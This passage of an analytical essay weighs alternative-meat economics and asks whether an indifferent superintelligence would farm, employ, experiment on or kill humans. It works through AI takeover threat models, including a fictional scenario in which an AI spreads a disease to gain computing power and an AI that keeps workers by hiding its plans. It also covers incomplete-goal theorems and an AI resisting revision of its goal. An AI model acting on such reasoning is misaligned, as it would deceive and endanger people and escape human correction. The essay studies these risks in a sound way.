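Plant-based meat has much cheaper ingredients than cultivated meat. Manufacturers usually heat soy or pea protein and force it through a machine that gives it a fibrous texture, then add fat and flavoring. Humbird puts the price of soybean meal for animal feed, which is nearly half protein, at $0.33 a kilogram. At that price, the protein in a kilogram of imitation chicken would cost about 14 cents. Protein pure enough for human food costs more, but soybeans don't have to make the product more expensive than chicken. Processing, marketing and small sales volumes probably raise the price more.

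Yet people have been buying less plant-based meat. Revenue at Beyond Meat, the best-known American producer, fell from $465 million in 2021 to $326 million in 2024. In July 2026 the Canadian manufacturer No Meat Factory, which makes plant-based meat for other brands, was preparing to close its only American factory (Bhowmik, 2026, *Alt-meat co-packer No Meat Factory to exit US*).

Microbes are easier to grow than animal cells because they multiply faster and have tough cell walls. Some companies sell the whole organism. Quorn, which consists mainly of a fungus, has been on sale in Britain since 1985. Other companies give microbes the gene for an animal protein, such as one found in egg white, so that the microbes produce it, much as Genentech did to make insulin.

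The cost of such proteins depends heavily on scale. Humbird fitted a formula to the prices of industrial enzymes and protein drugs:

price per kilogram = $79,400 × (tonnes produced per year)^−0.861.

This gives $29 at 10,000 tonnes a year and $4 at 100,000. If chicken is 20% protein, its protein costs about €12 a kilogram to produce, so a microbial protein could become cheaper somewhere between those volumes. But a trend across many products is only a rough guide to any one of them, and a purified protein is an ingredient that would still have to be made into a substitute for chicken.

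### Products, failures and bans in late 2026

On November 17, 2026, the California company Upside Foods began selling a new cultivated chicken to restaurants, universities and company cafeterias. It costs about as much as premium organic chicken, according to Ataman (2026), in *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*. The product also contains soy protein, pea fiber and olive oil, so its price is weak evidence of what the cells cost.

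Fox (2026) reports in *Cultivated chicken moves closer to mass production* that the launch included eight restaurants and that the plant can produce about 450 tonnes a year. The world's chicken farms produce that much in two minutes. The plant's capacity is still a large advance on a decade ago, when Upside's founder could afford to bring Friedrich and a friend only half a nugget each.

Other companies have done worse. Believer Meats has gone out of business, and Upside is interested in its factory (Harvey, 2026, *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*). In Singapore, which in 2020 became the first country to allow cultivated meat, GOOD Meat built a $46 million plant that never opened. Court officers have seized the equipment and will auction it on December 15 (Watson, 2026, *GOOD Meat's Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction*).

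The United States approved its first cultivated meat in 2023, and Israel and Australia have approved products since, but the European Union has not. Italy passed a ban in 2023. Florida and Alabama banned sales in 2024, and Mississippi, Montana, Indiana, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, although the Indiana and Texas bans last only two years. Arizona enacted a milder law in June 2026 that requires companies to label cultivated meat, according to *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'* (Giddens, 2026).

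A federal appeals court has upheld Florida's ban on cultivated meat, ruling that federal meat inspection law doesn't override it, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026). The Supreme Court's decision on Proposition 12, California's measure to help pigs, rested on different law. Together, the two rulings leave states with a good deal of power over the meat sold within their borders, which they can use to protect farmed animals or to ban a substitute for them.

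Friedrich argues that the science is sound and that slow regulators and too little investment are holding companies back. But investors have a reason to hesitate if a factory costs hundreds of millions of dollars and its product costs several times as much as chicken. GOOD Meat's chief executive told Watson's publication in 2025 that factories this expensive weren't commercially viable. Cultivated meat has been legal in Singapore for six years without replacing much chicken there, so bans can't be the main obstacle.

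The main obstacles to plant-based meat seem to be taste and habit. It is legal almost everywhere and made from cheap crops, yet most people still prefer meat. Cultivated meat may meet the same resistance once it is cheap. FoodNavigator reports that around half of consumers would try it, but many worry that it is unnatural or unhealthy. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) also reports doubts about whether it is safe and halal.

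### Would animal farming survive advanced AI?

Many people who work on AI safety expect advanced AI to end animal farming. Some think it will make cultivated meat cheaper than animal meat. Others think a world with superintelligence would be too strange for farming to continue. Humans might be extinct or live as digital minds that don't eat, and a company mining another planet would send robots rather than people who need food.

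Many animal advocates are less confident. They point out that AI would also make farming cheaper, by automating the work and improving the animals' genes and health. If a year's supply of animal meat cost $10 and cultivated meat $10.25, or the reverse, a rich person would buy whichever they liked better. People in this debate put the chance that advanced AI makes cultivated meat possible at about 80%, and the chance that it then displaces most farming at 40 to 70%. Multiplying these gives only a 32 to 56% chance that it ends factory farming.

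The advocates are probably right that neither cultivated nor farmed meat would be vastly cheaper than the other. Suppose robots built and ran both the tanks for growing cells and the sheds for raising animals at almost no cost, leaving crops as the main expense. Based on Humbird's figures, a kilogram of cells would take roughly 1.5 kilograms of corn and soybean meal. The 2005 broilers in Zuidhof's experiment ate 1.7 kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gained, or about 2.4 kilograms per kilogram of carcass, assuming the carcass is 70% of the bird's weight. Cells would therefore need about 40% less feed than the same weight of carcass, a saving that would matter to poor shoppers but hardly to very rich ones.

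It is less clear that people would keep wanting animal meat. People in today's surveys are judging a product that few have tasted, and eating habits can change a lot in two generations, as the rise in chicken consumption shows. AI might also help companies make cultivated meat that tastes better than chicken. But an AI that did what people asked might help them keep their traditions, including animal farming.

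Advocates also mention animals kept for research, fur, organs or companionship. Some of these uses could outlast meat farming, but they now involve far fewer animals. Laboratories use perhaps 200 million animals a year, compared with about 74 billion chickens slaughtered for food.

Farming might also survive in a kinder form. Meeting the Better Chicken Commitment adds about 47 cents to the cost of a kilogram of chicken, which people many times richer than people today would barely notice. They might still not pay it, since people today pass up welfare improvements that cost very little.

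Much of the dispute is about who will be in charge. If biological humans still make the decisions, their tastes and laws will matter, and the advocates' doubts are reasonable. If humans have died out or no longer eat, demand for meat will disappear however good the substitutes are.

### An optimizer with no taste for meat

An indifferent optimizer wouldn't care whether meat was natural or traditional, so it wouldn't face the obstacle that has held back plant-based meat. Cost would still matter. With 2026 technology, an optimizer that needed chicken muscle would farm chickens. A chicken keeps itself warm, fights off infections and grows on unsterilized feed, while Humbird's plant needs steel tanks and clean rooms to keep cells warm and uncontaminated. The optimizer would switch as soon as cells became slightly cheaper, whereas people might keep paying for meat from animals.

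But few goals require chicken muscle. An optimizer that needed only protein would have no reason to raise chickens, because it could already get protein from soybean meal for about 70 cents a kilogram, a small fraction of what protein from chicken costs.

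## Whether indifferent use of sentient beings tends toward suffering

If an optimizer needs sentient beings for something but does not aim to hurt them, any suffering must come from how it pursues its goal. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gives a general reason to expect harm. A system whose goal depends on only some of the variables it can change will often set the others "to extreme values", which can be terrible if people care about one of them.

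A variable missing from a goal goes to an extreme only if moving it helps achieve the goal. A self-driving taxi rewarded only for arriving early would drive as fast as it could, endangering its passengers even though nobody had told it to, but it would have no reason to change its paint color. Similarly, whether an indifferent owner would drive down the welfare of farm animals or captive humans depends on whether doing so helps the owner.

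### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of Russell's claim. Their model has three parts:

- The world has *L* attributes that a person values. The person's utility, *U*, rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited. Having more of any attribute uses some up, so past a certain point there must be less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum.
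- A robot gets a goal that counts only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. It keeps improving its score as far as the resources allow.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes, and get a higher score, so the world would not have settled.

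This minimum might be harmless, but the second theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. Suppose that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad for the person, as tends to happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. If a missing attribute can also fall far enough, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any level we name.

One of their examples shows how an incomplete goal can look harmless for a while. The designers of a video site value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of videos and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the site's software counts only revenue and engagement, the total can rise at first, reaching 20 when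 all four are at 5. But the software keeps increasing revenue and engagement until each is at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero (if that is their minimum), which brings the total down to about 14.

Now let the missing attribute be an animal's welfare. The first theorem would put it at its minimum, but the model assumes that welfare always uses up resources. On a farm, treating a sick hen can pay for itself. An owner who cares only about output will therefore lower welfare only as long as

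output gained from the resources saved > output lost because the animals do worse.

The left side was much larger in Cunningham's trial of crowded hens, but the right side was larger for chickens kept in dark sheds before farmers had vitamin D, because the birds went lame and died. McInerney's welfare–productivity curve has the same limit.

The model also assumes that the robot's goal never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do much better by revising the goal at regular intervals. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the person can ensure improvement by always choosing the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. Farm reform works a little like this. Proposition 12 made pork producers take account of a sow's need to turn around but not her hunger, which a later law could add. But this approach requires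 that someone outside can change the goal and that the robot doesn't prevent it.

Another remedy in the paper is to make the robot leave every missing attribute unchanged. This might protect people who were alive when an AI took power. It is less clear what the remedy would require for people the AI bred, since they would have no earlier level of welfare to preserve.

An AI with a modest goal might seem safer. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* imagines one that should produce exactly 15 widgets and loses points according to the square of its error. If *v* is the number of widgets,

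average score = −(variance of *v*) − (average of *v* − 15)².

The AI can make the last term zero by doing its job in the ordinary way. To reduce the variance, it has to control whatever makes production unpredictable, possibly including people. Boyd notes that chicken companies also valued predictability. So an AI that needed only a little from humans might still confine them. But it would have less reason to breed more of them or make each one produce as much as possible, because extra output would lower its score.

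Even a goal that mentions welfare can go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of *M*, but the agent must then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the whole cycle takes 1,000 steps and the designers mistakenly add a reward of *M*/20 for every step in the intermediate state. Pursuing the goal then earns about *M*/1,000 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns fifty times as much, so the agent never leaves it. An AI given a small reward for keeping people safe, as a means to their flourishing, might likewise lock them up forever to keep them safe.

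### When use leads to suffering

An indifferent owner is likely to cause lasting suffering when four conditions hold together:

1. The beings it uses can still suffer.
2. Their welfare uses up something the owner needs, such as space, feed or time.
3. They stay productive in distress.
4. Nobody with power over how they live cares enough to protect them.

The farm cases show what happens when all four hold and when one fails:

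| Case | Can suffer | Welfare is costly | Productive in distress | No protector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens in battery cages | yes | yes | yes | yes, where cages are legal | lives probably not worth living |
| Sows raised for the Californian market | yes | yes | yes | no | room to turn around, but still hungry |
| Chickens before vitamin D | yes | yes | no | yes | farmers let them out |
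| Beef cattle on pasture | yes | only slightly | yes | mostly | fairly good lives, by most ratings |
| Tractors that replaced horses | no | no | does not apply | does not apply | far fewer horses |

These conditions are not strictly necessary for suffering. Animals can also suffer because their owners are ignorant or slow to change. For example, hatcheries cut off shrimps' eyestalks even though intact females seem to breed better. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

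The four conditions also do not guarantee a life worse than nonexistence. Most broilers meet them all, and it is unclear whether their lives are worth living. The conditions give the owner a reason to lower welfare, but how low it goes depends on how much distress a sentient being can suffer and still do its job. A hen's body makes eggs without any effort of will, whereas fear or exhaustion might ruin the concentration and initiative that much human work requires.

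### Whether happy workers produce more

The fullest debate about this concerns brain emulations, or ems, which are hypothetical computer copies of human brains that could do paid work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2014 that anxious or unhappy ems might be more productive than happy ones. In a passage that Sotala and Gloor quote, he compares a life of full effort to running on a steep treadmill with no break until the runner dies, more than 49 years later.

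The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic. In *The Age of Em*, he expects ems to work most of the time but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor object that this depends on a lucky match between what is profitable and what feels good. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan thinks there would be no such match. In a 2016 Econlib post, he argues that research on motivation mostly studies people who are free to quit. He says terror works on people who can't quit, even when the job is complex. His example is the Soviet nuclear program, whose scientists worked in fear of Stalin and got results quickly.

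Caplan also tries to explain why slave owners often used rewards as well as threats. An owner who doesn't know what each slave can do will set some quotas too high and punish people who were already doing their best. An owner of ems could find out what they can do. In a later Econlib post (2016), he suggests making a few dozen copies of an em, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and using the results to judge every other copy.

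Between Caplan's two posts, Hanson reviewed research on the economics of slavery in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*. He accepts that plantation slaves plausibly produced more under threat of pain, even though their lives were worse. Owners tended to give slaves in complex jobs more discretion, rarely use pain and let them keep some of their earnings, because threats alone got poor results. Hanson expects most ems to have complex jobs. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that the first brain scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or people killed against their will.

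The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complains that some statements in the review are simply wrong. Hanson says that slaves made up about 10% of the population in the American South, which is clearly too low. In the 1860 census, they were about a third of the population of the slave states. That is still a minority, as Hanson says slaves usually were, and the error doesn't affect his distinction between simple and complex jobs.

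Caplan's Soviet example is also weak, because the scientists had privileges and patriotic motives as well as reasons to be afraid. Hanson's distinction fits the history better. But his concession about plantations matters more for the precedent, because it means owners have already found work that people can do productively while they suffer. A superintelligence would need people least for complex mental work, where good treatment improves output most. It might also use them for something that takes no effort from them, such as medical experiments, and then the need to keep them motivated wouldn't protect them.

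Copying increases the danger. Hanson points out that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive enslaved em could fill a whole sector of the economy. An owner would need to find only one mind that worked well under threat, even if most minds didn't.

### Breeding out the capacity to suffer

An owner could change the animals so that the same conditions hurt them less, instead of improving the conditions. In 1984 a strain of blind chickens appeared by accident in Canada. In large groups, the blind birds seemed less stressed than sighted ones and pecked one another less. In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson asked whether farmers should breed blind hens if they suffer less in crowded sheds, which he called the blind chicken problem.

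As with the pig modified to feel no pain, the answer depends partly on whether anything besides feelings is good for an animal. Another objection is that breeding blind hens makes a bad system easier to defend. Giving sighted hens more room would still be better, and blind hens seem like an improvement only if we assume the shed must stay crowded.

Philosophers also disagree about whether such animals suffer less. Other hens benefit when a blind hen pecks less, but the blind hen might be afraid in ways that are hard to see. Researchers were still studying this in October 2026, when they published a study of how fear develops in blind chickens.

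In 2009 the philosopher Adam Shriver went further and suggested genetically altering livestock to remove brain enzymes involved in pain. The most extreme proposals involve hypothetical animals with brains too small to feel anything. These animals would be a substitute for sentient livestock, morally much the same as meat grown in a tank.

An indifferent optimizer would make such changes only if they increased output. The blind strain has existed for four decades, yet egg producers still trim the beaks of sighted hens, so switching to blind hens is evidently not an easy way to make more money. An animal's ability to feel pain is also useful to its owner. People born without this ability often injure themselves without noticing, and a farmer would lose money on animals that did the same.

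An indifferent superintelligence might be able to separate the useful part of pain from the unpleasant part, but it would have a reason to do so only if the distress reduced output. So we can't count on it to end the suffering of captive humans, even if it could.

### Whether efficient methods leave suffering behind

Ben West offered the most optimistic view of indifference in 2017, arguing that people are generally "not evil, just lazy" and cause suffering when that is the easiest way to get what they want. He said the most efficient solutions don't seem to involve suffering, so people should move away from methods that do as technology improves. Tractors replaced mules, machines reduced the demand for slaves, and cultivated meat might one day replace farm animals.

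Buhler (2023), in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, accepts that progress has so far tended to favor methods that involve less suffering, but thinks West has the wrong explanation. Horses and slaves lost out to machines because of their physical limits, not their suffering. A tractor would outperform a horse even if horses felt nothing. Future beings may not have these limits, so Buhler sees no reason to expect the most efficient ones to be free of suffering.

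West replied with the example of Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. He is fairly confident that Quicksort doesn't suffer, and that an algorithm that did suffer while sorting would be slower. He wrongly called Quicksort provably the most efficient method. On some lists, a basic version takes far longer than other methods. This error doesn't undermine his point, since the other fast methods presumably don't suffer either. West admitted that he didn't know whether the same would be true of more complex algorithms.

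Buhler was sympathetic to the argument that suffering is an inefficient way to motivate a program, but said suffering might still be useful for other purposes, such as experiments on sentient minds. West answered that a few such cases wouldn't make the future bad overall, but Buhler hadn't claimed they would.

Vasco Grilo objected that suffering does limit how useful animals are, because severe pain usually comes with injury and death. Buhler replied that the limit comes from the animals' physical needs, since an animal with the same body but no feelings would need the same care. Grilo agreed.

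West had become less confident in his 2017 argument even before this exchange. In an earlier comment that Buhler quotes, West worried that suffering might be useful after all, and that the most efficient paperclip-making AI might be "one that's really sad about the lack of paperclips". Buhler doesn't find this example very convincing, and it is hard to see what sadness would add to a program that already pursued paperclips as hard as it could.

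Buhler is right about why machines replaced horses. The history of chicken farming also supports him, because technological advances like vitamin D and vaccines made it possible to keep birds in worse conditions. Technology can increase suffering for decades before a substitute arrives. But Buhler's explanation gives no reason to expect biological humans to stay useful. Like horses, they tire and need food, so machines could replace them for the same reasons.

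West's second argument is that technology reduces the effort it takes to avoid suffering. Buhler thinks this is probably sound, though weak on its own. The argument applies only to agents who care at least a little about suffering, because an optimizer that gives suffering no weight (*w* = 0) won't make even the smallest effort to avoid it.

### Digital minds

Buhler's reply matters most for digital minds, which don't tire and can exist in enormous numbers. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that include the possibility of 10²⁵ minds running on the energy of a single star. If even a tiny fraction of them suffered, their suffering would exceed all the suffering on farms.

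Some of the minds might be subroutines, which are parts of a larger program that take in information, compute something and return a result. *What are suffering subroutines*, on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that humans fit this description too and differ from simpler subroutines only in degree. The Center on Long-Term Risk's earlier *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that we might consider even automated stock trading at least somewhat conscious.

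Simple programs may feel nothing even if consciousness has no sharp boundary, because something that comes in degrees can still be absent. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that an accurate enough brain emulation would be conscious, but that any significant degree of consciousness takes significant computation and complexity. On their view, a superintelligence might use vast numbers of subroutines without causing a similarly vast amount of suffering.

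Sotala and Gloor are more worried about autonomous workers built by an AI. Animals probably evolved pain because it guides behavior, and it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI could therefore build workers that feel pain if that took the fewest resources to make them effective. It might also leave out most of their pleasures. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that already gave its workers everything they needed for the job would have little use for play.

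It isn't clear that learning requires bad feelings. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* discusses whether artificial minds could run on "gradients of bliss", always feeling good but feeling better when they did well. Something like this is mathematically possible. For example, suppose a program gets −5 for a bad result, 0 for an ordinary one and +5 for a good one at each step of a task that never ends. Adding 10 to every reward changes them to 5, 10 and 15 without changing the best way to behave. But nobody knows whether a negative number in a program has anything to do with feeling bad, so changing the numbers might not change the feelings.

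Simulations are harder to make painless. Sotala and Gloor discuss Bostrom's idea that an AI might study human psychology by simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious, then destroying them after getting its results. It might also rerun the evolution of life, with all the suffering of wild animals. If the AI were studying how terrified people behave, a simulation without terror could give the wrong answer. West's argument about efficiency has little force in that case, because the suffering is part of what the AI is trying to produce. But many questions don't require such detail. Forecasters already predict what people will buy or how they will vote without simulating anyone's mind.

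Good welfare may take far fewer extra resources for digital workers than for hens. A hen needs space, which a farmer could otherwise fill with another hen, but a contented program might need no more computing power than a miserable one. Bostrom and Shulman think it may be easier to achieve important goals without causing suffering when the minds involved are digital. They still call for early work on "avoiding outcomes analogous to factory farming", because the minds would have few protectors. Someone could create, imprison and mistreat a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone else noticing. Companies that made digital minds for profit might also lack the sympathy that parents normally feel for their children.

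Asking digital minds for consent wouldn't be enough to protect them. Bostrom and Shulman point out that designers could build a mind to accept misery, or that an unusually obedient mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They therefore advise against making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. They also want society to be able to inspect private computers that could hold such minds. A digital inspector could protect the owner's privacy by reporting any crime and then erasing its other memories. These protections depend on someone other than the owner being in charge, and an indifferent superintelligence without rivals would have no reason to allow inspections.

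*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) reports that most people are skeptical that AI can be sentient. If they are wrong about some future systems, billions or trillions of minds could work without relief. If admitting that these systems were sentient were expensive, policymakers, companies and customers would also have a financial reason to keep denying it, much as shrimp farmers have little reason to find out whether shrimp feel pain.

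Caviola also warns about the opposite mistake. People who wrongly thought AI systems were sentient might waste money on their welfare, oppose safety measures as "brainwashing", or give dangerous systems more freedom. This makes digital minds a harder case than shrimp, because overestimating the sentience of shrimp doesn't put human control of the world at risk.

Experts don't yet have a good way of comparing these harms with others. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One was harm to the welfare of AI systems, but the researchers left it out of their main comparison. Their severity scale covered harms such as deaths, financial losses and damage to human rights. It had no category for harm to an AI, so they told the experts to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult.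 The scale didn't directly include harm to animals either.

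## Whether a superintelligence would keep humans for their usefulness

Most people who fear superintelligence expect it to kill humans rather than farm them. The best-known case for this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If they are right, the argument from factory farming fails at step 1, because an AI would not keep people for their labor, just as modern farmers don't keep mules for plowing.

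### Why an AI might replace people instead of farming them

*Its Favorite Things*, on the book's website, makes two central points: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about humans even slightly. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Book Review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, people might be a good way to reach some of the AI's goals without being the best way. The AI could build better workers, get more from our atoms than from trading with us, and design pets that pleased it more.

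Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* They say the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and that the remaining horses survive because people like them. If someone had invented artificial horses that were cheaper and more fun to ride, even fewer real ones would be left. They describe the decline as a massive upsurge in death, but American farmers reduced their herds mainly by breeding fewer colts. An AI that wanted the land and materials people use might kill them rather than wait for them to die of old age.

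The reasoning comes down to a test. Keeping a person takes land, water, energy and perhaps guards. An indifferent optimizer will keep someone for use only if

what the person yields > what the best substitute would yield from the same resources.

This generalizes the test for keeping a horse, since growing a horse's feed takes up a field the farmer could have used for something else. We should also subtract any trouble people cause from the value they produce. Mowshowitz mentions that people might set off nuclear weapons or build a rival superintelligence, and that keeping them alive limits how much the AI can heat the planet while generating energy.

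By a rough calculation, feeding one person takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight, because the human body runs on about 100 watts and crops store at best about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would turn the same light into 2,000 watts of electricity, about as much as one or two of the most powerful AI chips use. If we ignore the cost of making the panels and machines, a superintelligence would have reason to keep a person for their usefulness only if the person were more useful than 2,000 watts of machinery. In 2026 a plumber still easily is, but a superintelligence could design much better machines.

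In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the hope that an AI with the whole Solar System to use would leave Earth alone. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and his wealth is no reason to expect him to give any particular stranger that amount. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would likewise lose a little energy by leaving a gap for Earth, and if it did not care about people, it would have no reason to accept the loss.

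This reply assumes that the AI always wants more energy. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep building AIs that pursue their goals aggressively, because those are the ones that solve difficult problems and make money. If an AI escaped to the woods to live on one solar panel, its developer would call that a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect some ambitious AIs, but it doesn't prove that all of them would be indifferent to people. An AI would give up so little energy by sparing humans that it could easily do so if it cared about them even slightly.

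### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reason to expect the strong to trade with the weak. David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, as long as its lead is larger in some goods than in others. This is the principle of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

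| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but its lead is larger in buns. So it makes all 60 buns and only 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted, and Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania five.

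By the same logic, an AI that was better than people at everything could still gain by trading with them. But the calculation applies only if the Sylvanians go on living in their country. If Freedonia could save three hours by seizing Sylvania's land and putting its own machines there, trade would still be better for Freedonia than no trade, but conquest would be better than trade. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where Native Americans' labor wasn't necessarily worth more than their land to the Europeans.

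People could also starve without any conquest. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports for $2, including the cost of its computers, and a person can write 10 in a day. Anyone who can use the AI will pay the person at most 2 cents for the day's work. The person may be relatively better at some other job, but that job may not pay enough to buy food either. Comparative advantage is a theory of how to divide up work to produce the most, and it doesn't guarantee wages that a worker can survive on.

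### People as imperfect substitutes for AI

Tabarrok argued in an article on horses that engines were better at practically all of a horse's jobs, but he thinks humans are in a stronger position. He thinks people and AIs are imperfect substitutes, so neither can fully replace the other and they can specialize and trade. People can also use new machines to get more done, which horses couldn't. Workers have received 50 to 60% of total income for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800.

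One could object that each of those machines did only some jobs, while a general AI could do all of them. Tabarrok answers that low-skilled workers already compete with a growing number of people who are better than them at everything, and their incomes have risen anyway. But those competitors also have to eat, and raising and training another one takes decades. An AI can be cheaper to run than a person is to feed, and its owner can copy it in minutes.

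Others point out that chess players still earn a living, although computers beat them easily, because people enjoy watching other people play. Tabarrok likewise expects humans to own the AIs and spend much of the profit on things that other humans make. This could keep many people employed in an economy that humans control. In a world run by an indifferent optimizer, people would be in the position of Harari's "useless class", but without rich humans to buy their work or hire them, so they would have to be useful to the AI itself.

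### Trading with ants

People who expect a superintelligence to ignore or kill us often say that humans don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace replies that ants would be worth trading with if we could talk to them. They could clean pipes, chase pests off crops and look for leaks inside walls. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3. For $5 a day, less than a human cleaner would charge, the colony could probably keep a small cafeteria's floor free of crumbs.

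Grace thinks we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or make an agreement with them. An AI could talk to us, so the comparison with ants is a poor reason to think it wouldn't trade with us. Grace admits that ants can do things people can't, whereas an advanced AI might eventually do everything people can, though people might remain useful in minor ways for a while.

One reply to Grace is that we would trade with ants only if nothing else could do the job with fewer resources, including ants we had engineered to eat less and ask for less. Another is that people rarely trade with useful animals they can direct. People breed dogs to be obedient. Beekeepers move hives wherever they like, take the honey and leave cheap syrup in its place. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and used this ability to give orders.

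These examples show that a weaker party needs both something to sell and the ability to refuse. If Grace is right that people would stay useful for a while, that supports step 1 of the argument from factory farming, but it doesn't mean the AI would pay them. So the possible uses of people need a closer look, including how long each would last.

### Labor before there are enough robots

An AI that took control of the world in late 2026 would still need people. AI does a growing share of programming and office work, but people do most of the physical work it depends on. They mine copper, build chip factories, maintain power lines and repair the machines that make other machines. If an AI killed everyone before it could replace this labor, its computers would eventually stop working.

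In the fictional scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people are useful to the AI only until it has robots to replace them. According to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, the AI releases a slow disease that causes cancer and that only the AI can treat, and only partly. As institutions collapse, sick and frightened people give it more and more computing power in the hope of better treatments, and it uses the time to build the robots.

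How long a superintelligence would need human workers depends mostly on how fast robots can build more robots. Suppose it starts with machines that can do the work of 5 million people and needs enough to replace a billion. The machines' capacity would have to grow 200-fold, which takes between seven and eight doublings. If capacity doubles every year, the AI needs people for almost eight years, and if it doubles every three months, for about two. These numbers are invented, and the first doublings might be slow because people would have to build much of the equipment. Still, the dependence would last for generations only if a superintelligence made slow progress in robotics despite being much better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. It seems more likely to last a few years, or a decade or two.

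If a superintelligence needed human workers only for the few years it took to build enough robots, it would not have time to farm them in the full sense, which includes breeding them. Someone has to feed a child for at least 15 years before it can do much skilled work, compared with about three for a colt. American breeders cut back on colts long before tractors could do everything a horse did. An AI that expected to have enough robots in ten years would have even less reason to breed human workers, and would use the people who were already alive.

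It might not need to confine them either. Running a power station takes skill and initiative, and most people already do such jobs for wages. It might most easily keep them working by paying them and hiding what would happen later. That would end terribly for people, but most of them would be better off with a few more years of ordinary life than dying at once. Forced labor is more likely where the work is simple and guards are cheap, as on plantations. If robotics proved far harder than expected, forced labor could last much longer, and factory farming would be a closer precedent.

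### Experiments on people

An AI might also want to study people. Tomasik suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that a rogue AI could take samples, save specimens and run laboratory experiments before destroying life on Earth. It might, for example, want to know what other intelligent species are like so that it could prepare to meet one.

Tomasik argues that simulating a physical process in full detail seems to take more matter and energy than the process itself. When he wrote, simulating the folding of one protein took a supercomputer and was still far slower than the real process. So a living human body might be the most efficient fully accurate model of a human body. For many questions a rougher model would be enough, and the AI could use simulated minds instead, which might also suffer.

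An AI that kept humans for experiments would gain little by treating them well, so their fate could easily be worse than extinction. But it would probably not keep billions of them. Laboratories today use far fewer animals than farms do, because everyone can use a result once a scientist has it, whereas a chicken feeds a family only once. The AI would eventually run out of useful questions about human biology, although it might keep a small breeding population in case it thought of new ones.

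### Backup caretakers and hostages

*Living with AGI How to Avoid Extinction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that an AI would keep a small human population as a backup, to look after its machines if a catastrophe disabled its other systems. On this view, the AI would strictly control their number but try to keep them happy, because contented caretakers are more reliable. A commenter objected that this seems surprisingly inefficient for a superintelligence. The objection is convincing, since an AI could store spare robots in several well-protected places, and they wouldn't need food or company. If the essay is right, people would have little freedom but might live fairly well.

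People might also be valuable because another agent cares about them. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter asking a future AI to spare humanity, lists the existence of other powerful agents among the things its authors can't predict. Such an agent could be a second AI or an alien civilization. If it offered something in return for humans living well, even an indifferent AI would have a reason to treat them well, much as California law gave pork producers a reason to let sows turn around.

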